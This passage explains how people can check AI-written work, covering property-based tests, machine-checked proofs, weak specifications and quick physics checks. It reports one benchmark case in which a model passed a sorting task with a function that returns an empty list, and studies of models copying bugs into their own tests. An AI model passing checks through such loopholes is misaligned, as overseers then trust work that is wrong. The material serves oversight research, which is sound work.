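In October 2026, Naziri and colleagues tested whether the same agent works beyond Python libraries. They ran it with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including the compilers GCC and Clang, the database PostgreSQL and the remote-login program OpenSSH. Most of these programs take text in a specific language, so the agent had to generate valid database queries, configuration files or C programs. For each program, the researchers supplied only a small piece of code to run it and return its output.

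They reported 180 bugs. Other people had independently reported 44 of these after the model's training data ended. Of the other 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 as new bugs, rejected 3, and not yet answered about the rest. The confirmed new bugs include at least one in each of the ten programs. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or unhandled errors. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if someone has stated what the result should be. For example, when a user scheduled a job for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, a tool that lists upcoming jobs also included midnight on Monday, which wouldn't look wrong to someone who hasn't read the manual.

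The low number of rejections reflects heavy filtering. Another AI agent discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers reproduced each remaining bug before reporting it. In a sample of 30 unfiltered test failures, only 9 were real bugs.

### Inputs that the generator never draws

Testing a correct property won't expose a bug if the generator never produces the inputs that trigger it. Someone testing the bill function might regard leftover cents as an awkward special case and generate only totals that divide evenly. The faulty function would then pass however long the test ran.

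AI agents often write generators that miss the inputs that trigger a bug. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to find them by testing what the documentation promises. The agents found between 42% and 83%, depending on the model. In a sample of the failures, 62% were problems with the generator. In half of those, the agent had filtered out exactly the inputs that trigger the bug, and in the other half, it had chosen too narrow a range of values. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that returned the wrong answer for zero and negative numbers. The model's generator started at 1, so it missed the bug. Ordinary tests written by the same model included zero and negative numbers and caught it. Across the study's 16 faulty functions, each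 kind of test caught 11 bugs, and the two together caught 13.

An agent's instructions also affect how thoroughly it tests. When Jing and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a failing test, it usually stopped after one bug and found 39% of the bugs overall. When they asked it to test the whole specification with Hypothesis, it found 81%.

On large programs, an agent's generators also reach less of the code than specialised tools do. Naziri and colleagues compared the agent with mature *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs, mostly to make it crash. They measured coverage as the number of branches in the code that the tests ran. On GCC, Clang and PostgreSQL, the agent's tests reached 73% to 85% of the best fuzzer's coverage. This comparison favours the fuzzers, because they exercised the whole program while the agent tested only 30 features of each. On PyTorch,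 a machine-learning library, all the tools tested the same 50 functions and the agent had the highest coverage. But the fuzzers also found crashes that the agent missed. On the two compilers, one fuzzer found 23 crashes and the agent found 4, with none in common. Naziri and colleagues suggest using a fuzzer to generate the inputs and a language model to propose the properties.

Some properties are hard to check even with the right input, because they concern behaviour that the output doesn't reveal. Cronie, a program that runs jobs at scheduled times, reads a file in which some lines are settings and others are jobs. The manual defines which is which, but cronie doesn't report how it has read a given line. Cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, so to find out, the agent wrote a file with 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. If cronie treats the extra line as one more setting,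 the file exceeds the limit and produces an error. If cronie treats it as a job, there is no error. This test required knowledge of the limit, which the model happened to have. Without such knowledge, a tester may be unable to check a property even when it is clear and documented.

### When the code and the property share a mistake

Suppose the model that wrote the faulty bill function also writes its tests and repeats the mistake in them. It writes the property "every share equals the total divided by the number of diners, rounded to the cent", which the function satisfies on every possible input. The property is precise, and a reader might well approve it.

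People make this error too. Canedo tested an air traffic control simulator in which waiting aircraft fly a racetrack-shaped loop. The loop should be twice as wide as the aircraft's turning radius, and a test checked that the width was within 6% of that value. But the test took the turning radius from the simulator's code. When a planted fault lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, the loop became 24% narrower, the expected width shrank by the same amount, and the test passed. After Canedo took the expected value from the published flight procedure instead, the tests caught 8 more of 46 planted faults. These figures come from a single system, but any test that calculates its expected value with the code it is testing can miss a fault in that code, because the fault may change the expected and actual values together.

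A language model that has read faulty code can copy its behaviour into tests, even without calling the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written, and had each model write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step while it could see the code made no real difference. The researchers deliberately chose faults that are hard to detect, which helps explain why both figures are low. But even with the code hidden, the tests missed three quarters of the faults, so a new conversation with the same model is far from an independent check.

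Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same effect with real bugs in Java programs. They counted tests that fail on the buggy version and pass on the corrected one, which catch the bug, and tests that do the reverse, which treat the bug as correct behaviour:

| What the model could see | Tests that catch the bug | Tests that require the bug |
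|---|---|---|
| Corrected code | 8.51% | 0.46% |
| Buggy code | 2.98% | 3.84% |
| Only a description that the model wrote from the buggy code | 4.50% | 2.69% |
| That description and the buggy code | 3.17% | 3.80% |

Writing a description of what the code is meant to do and then hiding the code recovers part of the loss, but most of that benefit disappears if the code stays in view. The models that wrote the largest share of useful tests for corrected code also tended to be the most misled by buggy code. The models in both studies were small or are now more than a year old, so the newest ones may do better.

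Both studies used ordinary tests, and properties are probably somewhat safer. A model can write "the shares add up to the total" without working out any expected output, so it has fewer chances to copy a wrong one. Tanaka and colleagues discarded 7 of the 146 property-based tests in their study because the tests were wrong, compared with 48 of 468 ordinary ones. But code can satisfy a property even when the model has misunderstood the task. If the model wrongly believes that the bill already includes the service charge, the shares will still add up, but to the wrong total.

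One way to grade properties is to plant faults in the program and count how many the properties detect. This exposes properties that are true but useless. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a check that a list has at least zero elements, which no program can fail. In the paper's tests, an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, added checks to correct programs and scored 0.63 out of 1 for checks that hold on correct runs, but only 0.26 for checks that reject faulty variants.

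This kind of grading would also have exposed the circular test in the flight simulator. But it can't expose a misunderstanding of the task, because the planted faults are changes to what the code does now. If the code and the properties both leave out the service charge, the properties can still reject every planted fault and get full marks.

Finding that error requires a source independent of the model. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, 78% of the properties came from the programs' documentation, which existed before the agent was run. New code written by an AI system may have no documentation except what the same system wrote. In that case, the most independent source is the person who asked for the program. They may not be able to review 900 lines of code, but they can read "the shares add up to the total on the receipt" and notice that the receipt doesn't include service.

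## Machine-checked proofs, and whether the proved statement is the intended one

A test can only sample a program's inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Until recently such proofs were rarely practical, because proofs about real programs are long and people make mistakes in them. *Proof assistants* such as Lean and Isabelle catch the mistakes by checking every step mechanically, and AI systems now do much of the writing. But somebody still has to compare the proved statement with what they wanted. For example, a proof that the shares of a restaurant bill always add up to the total is little help if the total leaves out the service charge.

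### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A mathematician can prove in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even. A proof assistant needs a definition, say that n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k, and then every step:

1. Since m is even, m = a + a for some a.
2. Since n is even, n = b + b for some b.
3. Substituting gives m + n = (a + a) + (b + b).
4. Rearranging gives m + n = (a + b) + (a + b).
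5. So m + n has the form that the definition requires, with k = a + b.

Step 4 combines several steps, each applying a rule such as x + y = y + x at one place in the formula. Users rarely write these out and instead call a *tactic*, a program that searches for them. The resulting proof is a certificate, which is checked by the *kernel*, a small program at the core of the proof assistant. Each step must follow from one of the kernel's few built-in rules or from a theorem it has already checked. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't, so it doesn't matter if a tactic has bugs or if an AI system guessed the steps.

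If every step of a formal proof is valid, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions, whereas a report or a plan can be flawed as a whole even when each part is fine on its own. This is because each step of the proof identifies exactly which earlier statements it uses, and terms can't change meaning partway through. The kernel can therefore check the whole proof one step at a time, without analyzing the overall argument.

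The trusted base stays short however long the proof is. It consists of the kernel, the axioms (statements accepted without proof), the final statement, and every definition that statement depends on. The axioms need checking because anyone could declare the theorem itself to be an axiom and "prove" it in one step. Definitions used only inside the proof don't need checking. If a proof about whole numbers uses an incorrect definition of some curve and the kernel accepts the proof, the result about whole numbers still holds.

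In Dafny and Verus, two tools for verifying programs, the programmer writes a specification made up of a *precondition*, which the inputs must satisfy, and a *postcondition*, which the result must satisfy. The tool turns the program and its specification into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver. This saves a lot of work, but the solver and the translation into formulas become part of the trusted base, and both are much larger than Lean's kernel.

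### How far this now reaches

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles had announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to close, with help from a former student towards the end.

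Dozens of Claude agents wrote the Lean proof in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. It follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. At 13 million lines, it is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. Nobody has to read all this. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib, so the agents hadn't proved something easier by mistake.

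In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, roughly as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the theorem lists all of them. The human proof runs to 10,000 to 15,000 pages in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, formalized the proof in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A reader has more to check in this statement than in that of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the list includes several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, and each family and each exceptional group needs a definition. If one definition were accidentally so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would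 be trivial.

Proofs about software now take less work too. The best-known older example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

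The guarantees can be narrow, though. For one library written for RISC-V processors, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs with several threads, or other programs that use the library. It also doesn't show that the results are correct, so the same guarantee would hold if every function in the library ignored its input and returned zero.

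### A specification that the empty list satisfies

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on *vericoding*, its term for writing a program from a formal specification and proving that the program meets it. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do much better. But in one of the Lean tasks the problem was the specification, so a better model would not have helped.

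The task was to sort a list of whole numbers and remove duplicates. Put into words, the specification has two clauses:

- For every number x, x is in the output if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output.
- The output is in ascending order.

A model submitted a function that returns the empty list for every input, with a valid proof that it meets the specification. The first clause requires that, for every x, x is in the output if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output. Nothing occurs in an empty list, so both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every x, which makes the clause true. The second clause requires the output to be in order, and an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

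| Output for the input 3, 1, 3 | First clause | Second clause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 (correct) | holds | holds | accept |
| empty | holds | holds | accept |
| 3 | holds | holds | accept |
| 1, 3, 3 | fails for x = 3, which occurs twice | holds | reject |
| 1, 3, 7 | fails for x = 7, which isn't in the input | holds | reject |
| 3, 1 | holds | fails | reject |

The specification rules out extra numbers, duplicates and the wrong order, but it lets a program drop any of the input numbers. For an input with k different values, it accepts 2^k outputs, one for each way of choosing which values to keep. The example list that came with the task has six different values, so the specification accepts 64 outputs, only one of which is correct. Moving "exactly once" out of the first clause fixes this. One clause then requires that x is in the output if and only if it is in the input, and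 another requires that no number occurs twice in the output.

Somebody would have noticed if the specification had been too strong instead of too weak. If it had required every whole number to occur exactly once in the output, for example, no finite list could have satisfied it, and every attempted proof would have failed until someone looked into it. When a specification is too weak, the proof succeeds, often more easily than it should, so nothing prompts anyone to look for the mistake. A single ordinary test on a non-empty list would have caught the faulty function.

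Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of successful solutions, five for each combination of language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. The models solving these tasks had met the benchmark's requirements, since they received only the formal specification and no description of its purpose.

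### When a model writes the specification

Most people who want a program start from a description in ordinary language, and those who can't write formal specifications may ask a model to do it. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. For each problem, a model wrote a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, and the researchers converted these into code they could run on examples.

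A good specification must accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The examples to reject came mostly from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every example on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21% and 26%, partly because much of what they wrote didn't compile. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the researchers had tested only the examples that specifications should accept.

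In one problem, the input is a list of n rectangles, some n − 1 of which are guaranteed to share a point, and the program must return a point that lies in at least n − 1 of them. Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex both wrote preconditions that check each rectangle's coordinates but omit this guarantee. The preconditions therefore accept three well-formed rectangles even when no point lies in two of them. The missing condition is a global invariant of the input, so checking each rectangle separately can't detect when it fails. Nobody could prove a correct program correct with these preconditions, because no right answer exists for those three rectangles.

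In another problem, the program has to split the whole numbers in a range into pairs with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that checks only that the two numbers in each pair are "not both even". This condition is necessary, since two even numbers share the factor 2, but it isn't sufficient. For the range 3 to 6, the right answer is (3, 4) and (5, 6), but a verifier using this postcondition could certify a program that returns (3, 6) and (4, 5), even though 3 and 6 share the factor 3.

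A third case would be easy to miss in review. The program had to choose four sticks that form a rectangle and minimize a certain ratio. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a function for comparing the ratios of two rectangles, but the postcondition it wrote never calls that function and so accepts any rectangle the sticks can form.

These mistakes don't usually come from failing to understand the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where every input had a single correct output and GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. It also did not reliably catch errors in its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that compiled but failed on at least one example.

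Testing a specification on examples doesn't catch every error either. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took generated programs that Verus had accepted and checked whether their specifications had trivial conditions, whether they separated right from wrong outputs on a set of examples, and whether Verus could prove them equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed without a flag. One function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection, but its specification required only that the output be as short as the shortest list. Given the lists (1, 2) and (3), the specification allows the answer (9), which is not one of them.

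Some of those flags are probably false alarms, because Verus can fail to prove an equivalence that holds. The researchers also picked out 61 of the 762 reference specifications for closer review and judged 36 probably defective. When they repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison with it were equivalent to the repaired version.

A model that can see faulty code may also write a specification to match it, just as models copy bugs into tests. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but some passed because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or included the bug as intended behavior. More elaborate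 prompting only partly helped. Reasoning about the program in ordinary language better predicted whether the code met the requirement.

### Verified programs with almost nothing to prove

A verifier can also accept a program that has no postcondition constraining its result. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single figure for "verified" programs combines three separate questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program's postcondition refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what the user asked for.

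They first reran a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, which is then translated into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. On two other benchmarks, 2.7% and 2.3% of accepted programs had a postcondition of that kind.

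Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves some useful things, such as that the program eventually stops. But a function meant to return the largest number in a list could always return 0 and still count as verified. The proofs therefore weren't evidence that the programs were fine, though most were, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests.

The 94.7% is more informative than the 1.9%, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. The likely cause is the prompt, since the example program in the published method has no postcondition and the model followed its form. Vempaty and colleagues blame how such results are reported rather than the method.

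Their own system rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (15%) on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. A more direct check turns each postcondition into runnable code and tests whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed every hidden test on the second set, only 535 (41%) had specifications that passed this check and a similar one on the precondition. So a program can be correct and have a valid proof even though its specification would also accept a wrong program.

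### Two verified programs that disagree

Finding a weak specification by reading it is hard, but proving that it is weak takes only two programs and an input. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input. Their tool looks for weakness in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the program, for example by adding 1 to a number, swapping two elements of a list, or replacing the whole program with one that returns a default value.
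2. Run Dafny on each copy with the specification unchanged, and keep the copies that verify.
3. Run the original and the surviving copies on random inputs that satisfy the precondition.
4. If two outputs differ, save both programs and the input as a certificate.

One program in their data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is higher than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative. The tool replaced the program with "return 0", which Dafny also verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. A reader can see from these outputs that the specification allows two different answers, without understanding the ladder problem or trusting the tool's search.

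To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the original twice on the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny verifies calls using only the called program's specification, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if the specification allows only one output for that input. Both kinds of certificate depend on trusting Dafny and a validator that checks that nobody has tampered with the original program or its specification.

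Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks. The tool produced certificates for 91.3% of them without help, and the researchers supplied the rest. They found 3,323 weak specifications and 587 strong ones. Many of the weak ones were intentional, because in the larger benchmark a model was asked to write one strong and one weak specification per problem. But the certificates contradicted the benchmarks' labels for 16.3% of the programs. In the smaller, hand-labelled benchmark, 19 of the 20 disagreements were weak specifications that had been labelled strong.

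Experts make this mistake too when they write specifications for real systems. IronFleet is a verified system for coordinating several computers. Its program carried out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. Silva and colleagues recount that other researchers turned off the code that filters out repeated requests, and that the altered program still passed verification.

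However, a strong specification isn't necessarily the intended one. "Every share equals the total divided by the number of diners, rounded to the cent" is strong because it allows exactly one result for each bill, but it is still wrong. The three properties that describe a correct split are weak by this definition, because they leave open who pays the extra cent. The tool can reveal that freedom, but a person has to decide whether it matters, based on what the diners want.

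### Whether stating what one wants is as hard as writing the code

Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. The argument is mainly about cost. Verification has been rare because, for most software, proofs cost more than the bugs they would prevent, and perhaps only a few hundred people in the world can write them. Models can now write proofs, and their tendency to make things up does no harm because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Eventually people might stop looking at AI-written code, just as programmers don't look at the machine code a compiler produces. Kleppmann accepts that the challenge then is to get the specification right, but considers writing one "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand.

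John Wentworth, who doubts that checking is easy, imagines someone who outsources part of an app and gets back a large amount of C code. Formal verification could in principle prove that the code does what the customer wants, but stating what the customer wants in a formal language can take at least as much work as writing the code. Verification also assumes that the customer knows exactly what they want.

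Kleppmann compares writing a specification with writing a proof, and Wentworth compares it with writing the program, so both can be right. For oversight, the most important comparison is between checking a specification and checking the code, and which is easier depends heavily on the task.

The specification for sorting takes two lines, even if the sorting program is complicated. The specification "no memory errors" barely changes from one library to the next, which helps explain how Claude could write proofs for 123 of them. When a programmer rewrites a working program to make it faster, the old version can serve as the specification. In all these cases the specification is simpler than the code because it doesn't have to be efficient, or even describe how to get the answer.

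Sometimes, though, the specification is nearly the same as the program. One task in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues asks how many multiples of k lie between a and b. Its specification defines the answer by a formula: divide b by k and round down, do the same with a − 1, and subtract the second result from the first. A program can calculate that formula, and a proof that it does so is no evidence that the formula is right. A better specification would define the answer as the number of whole numbers from a to b that k divides, which anyone can check against the question. But many programs have no simpler description. Software that calculates income tax has to follow hundreds of rules and exceptions, and a formal specification would have to repeat them all.

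Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, an account by the cryptography company Succinct, describes a difficult case in which Claude helped formalise about thirty pages of new arguments in Lean. The work took one to two times as many human hours as writing the paper, compared with the usual ten times. It also revealed that a privacy guarantee was slightly weaker than the paper had claimed. Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own, and most of the human effort went into the definitions and statements, which can run to a thousand lines for a full cryptographic protocol. Reviewing them was still much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

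The mistakes in those definitions were easy to overlook. Claude repeatedly mixed up the order of "for every" and "there is". "For every lock there is a key that opens it" is true of any ordinary building, while "there is a key that opens every lock" requires a master key. In symbols, the two differ only in the order of their first few characters. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than a real attacker would, which makes a security theorem easier to prove but less useful. The kernel can't detect either mistake, because both produce meaningful statements. Dalal found most of these problems only after building a page that showed each formal statement next to its English version. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and use the model only for the proofs.

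## Quick checks on derivations that are not formalised

Most derivations in physics, and many in mathematics, never get a machine-checked proof. An expert who receives one usually tests the result before reading the steps, by checking that the units match, that simple cases come out right and that energy is conserved. These tests take minutes, and each one checks an invariant of the final formula. Passing them is only weak evidence that the reasoning is correct, because two mistakes can cancel and leave a correct formula.

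### A wrong formula that passes most checks

A ball of mass m₁ and speed v runs head-on into a ball of mass m₂ that is at rest. The collision is elastic, meaning that the balls lose no energy of motion. Suppose an AI system derives, over two pages, that the first ball's velocity afterwards is

v(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²).

The correct formula is the same without the squares, v(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

Checking the units doesn't reveal the mistake. The top and bottom of the fraction are both in square kilograms, so they cancel and leave a velocity, as they should.

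The natural limiting cases don't reveal the error either. If the balls have equal masses, the first one should stop, and the formula gives 0. A ball that hits something very light should carry on at almost v, and one that hits something very heavy should bounce back at almost the same speed. The wrong formula gives v and −v in these limits. It also passes a mirror-symmetry check, since if the ball arrives from the other side, v changes sign and so does the result.

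Conservation laws are more useful here, but they need both balls' velocities and the formula gives only one. Momentum (mass times velocity) can supply the other, because its total stays the same. Energy (half the mass times the speed squared) is then available as a test. Take m₁ = 2, m₂ = 1 and v = 3:

| | First ball | Second ball | Momentum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
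| After, wrong formula | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6 | 6.12 |
| After, correct formula | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The velocities 1.8 and 2.4 are wrong only because this collision is elastic. They look reasonable because two balls of soft clay could move off at those velocities, since a soft collision loses energy.

Someone without a good instinct for numbers could search for a small counterexample by trying whole-number masses in order. With masses 1 and 1, the wrong formula conserves energy. With m₁ = 1, m₂ = 2 and v = 3, the energy rises from 4.5 to 7.38, and the search is over. In fact almost any choice would have worked. If r is the ratio m₂/m₁, the fraction of the energy that goes missing is

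4r²(1 − r)/(1 + r²)²,

where a negative value means that energy has been created. This is zero only if r is 0 or 1, and it approaches zero as r grows without limit. Those are exactly the three limiting cases above, so the cases a physicist would naturally try first are the only ones in which this formula is right.

It would be a mistake to conclude that conservation laws are simply the better check. The table below compares the two formulas with three other wrong ones, using the same masses and speed for the energy:

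| Formula | Units | Equal masses | Very light target | Very heavy target | Energy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), correct | right | right | right | right | 9 |
| v(m₁² − m₂²)/(m₁² + m₂²) | right | right | right | right | 6.12 |
| 2v(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂) | right | right | wrong | wrong | 6 |
| (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂) | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 14.33 |
| v | right | wrong | right | wrong | 9 |

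The formula in the last row describes a first ball that keeps moving as if it had missed the second. It therefore conserves momentum and energy, but it fails the equal-mass check. The other three incorrect formulas pass that check because they contain the factor m₁ − m₂, which is zero when the masses are equal. Checks differ in which errors they can detect, so adding one that relies on a different fact is usually more useful than repeating one that has already passed.

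Two checks can also catch an error together that neither catches alone. The laws of motion are the same for any observer moving at constant velocity. To an observer moving with the first ball, that ball is at rest and the second one approaches at speed 3. With the balls' roles exchanged, the wrong formula gives the second ball a final velocity of 1.8 relative to this observer, or 4.8 relative to the ground. The formula's velocities for the two balls then give a total momentum of 2 × 1.8 + 4.8 = 8.4 instead of 6. The correct formula gives velocities of 1 and 4, and a total momentum of 2 × 1 + 4 = 6.

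### Choosing a case where something is known

*Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicists use checks like these. A short program can check units once somebody has stated the unit of each symbol. But matching units are necessary for an equation to be correct, not sufficient. The time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Replacing 2π with 3 or 50 would make the formula wrong but leave the units correct.

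Limiting cases can catch more, but someone has to choose them. Hofmann and colleagues use the example of an object sliding down a slope at angle α with friction μ. Its acceleration is

g(sin α − μ cos α).

At 90° the slope is vertical and nothing presses the object against it, so the object should be in free fall, and the formula correctly gives an acceleration of g. The formula also gives a number at 27°, but nobody knows what that number should be without measuring it. Some extreme values are uninformative too. For an object falling through air, the final speed becomes infinite as gravity grows without limit, which is plausible but is almost no evidence that the formula is right.

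A badly chosen case can also cause a false alarm. On a level surface, where α is 0, the slope formula gives −μg, which seems to imply that a block at rest on a table will start moving by itself. The formula is correct, but it only describes an object that is already sliding, and the reader has to know that to interpret the result.

The physicists whom Hofmann and colleagues surveyed also thought that checking limiting cases was harder for students than checking units. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the difficulty at 0.51 for limiting cases and 0.30 for units. The survey covered only 31 physicists, all from one faculty, but the result fits earlier studies, which found that students often pick limiting cases that are correct but uninformative.

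An overseer can automate only part of the work of checking limiting cases. A language model can suggest cases, but a model that has just derived a wrong formula may suggest the same ones it used in the derivation, much as models copy their own bugs into tests.

### Unit checks as models improve

The value of a simple check also depends on how often a model makes the mistake that the check detects. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) presents a system that looks for scaling laws in physical data. A language model reads a description of the problem, picks out the physical quantities and assigns units to each. A reviewer, GPT-5 mini, compares the units with entries retrieved from a library of 247 quantities. If it finds a conflict, the first model can revise its answer once.

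The researchers tried this with three successively newer models on ten problems, each in two wordings, with ten repetitions. That makes 200 trials per model:

| Model | Success before revision | Success after revision | Gain in percentage points | Failed trials repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89% | 52.5 | 105 of 127 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 97% | 15 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% | 2 | 4 of 7 |

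The gain is much smaller for GPT-5 mini, mainly because it had fewer failures to fix. Revision fixed 83% of the failures for each of the two older models and four of GPT-5 mini's seven, but seven failures are too few to conclude much from the lower rate. GPT-5 mini is itself more than a year old, and the best current models probably make even fewer of these mistakes. Checking their units is still sensible if it takes almost no effort. But when a model hardly ever gets units wrong, passing the check is very weak evidence that the rest of its derivation is right.

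The check itself may also have contributed less than the large gain for GPT-4o mini suggests, because the reviewer was a stronger model and the experiment had no comparison in which GPT-4o mini tried again without the review. The experiment also didn't test derivations, since the reviewer compared the units with reference entries instead of comparing the two sides of an equation. Using reference entries has some advantages, though. One entry helped to correct GPT-5 mini when it took the symbol η to mean magnetic diffusivity instead of electrical resistivity.

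When GPT-5 mini both wrote and reviewed the answers, the first review used about two and a half times as much text as the original answer. Language-model reviewers also raised false alarms. Six trials on surface roughness failed because of problems with the reviewer's own corrections and citations, even though all the assigned units were right. Three of those trials account for half of GPT-4.1 mini's remaining failures.

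### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

In February 2025, models still could not solve most of the research-level problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025). *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from experts in different areas of physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for under $3 each on average.

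Astra's score looked worse at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected these, and Astra's answer proved right in every case.

Chandra and colleagues don't identify the problems or explain the errors, so readers can't tell which quick checks would have settled the disagreements. But any such check needs a condition that one of the two answers violates, and several problems in the collection have one.

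One problem starts from a series for π that contains an adjustable number λ. Changing λ changes every term after the first, but the total should still be π. With λ = 10, the first five terms add up to about 3.1424. The task is to derive another such series, which takes specialist knowledge, but anyone with a computer can add up the terms. If an expert and a model derived different series and only one approached π, that would settle the disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5 got part of this problem wrong because it was mistaken about how fast the series converges. Comparing the errors after ten, twenty and forty terms would probably have exposed the mistake.

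In another group of problems, the task is to find out whether a certain kind of move can turn one network of 12 to 14 nodes into another and, if so, the fewest moves needed. Suppose the expert's answer is eight and the model's is six. If the model also lists its six moves, a short program can carry them out, and if they work, the expert's answer is wrong. A working list shows that six moves are enough, but it doesn't rule out a shorter solution.

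In a third problem, the obvious special case would miss a serious mistake. The problem asks for a rule relating coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on in any number of spacetime dimensions, and tells the solver to confirm that in four dimensions the rule gives the relation

c₀ − c₁ + c₂ = 0.

The general rule multiplies each coefficient by a weight. In four dimensions all the weights happen to be 1, so a solver who had forgotten them would still pass. The final question is about seven dimensions, where the weights are 1, 4, 10 and 20. With c₀ = 7, c₁ = −2 and c₂ = 5, the correct equation is

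7 + 8 + 50 − 20c₃ = 0,

so c₃ is 3.25. Without the weights it would be 14. Substituting the answer into the original expression, which has to be zero at one particular angle, would catch the omission.

Most of these checks need more than the final number. Chandra and colleagues turned every answer into numbers so that grading wouldn't depend on a language model to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. This is a good way to compare answers, but it removes much of what a physicist would test. In the collision example, nobody can check the units of a bare "1.8" or see what happens to it when the masses are equal. An overseer who wants a number should also ask for the general formula.

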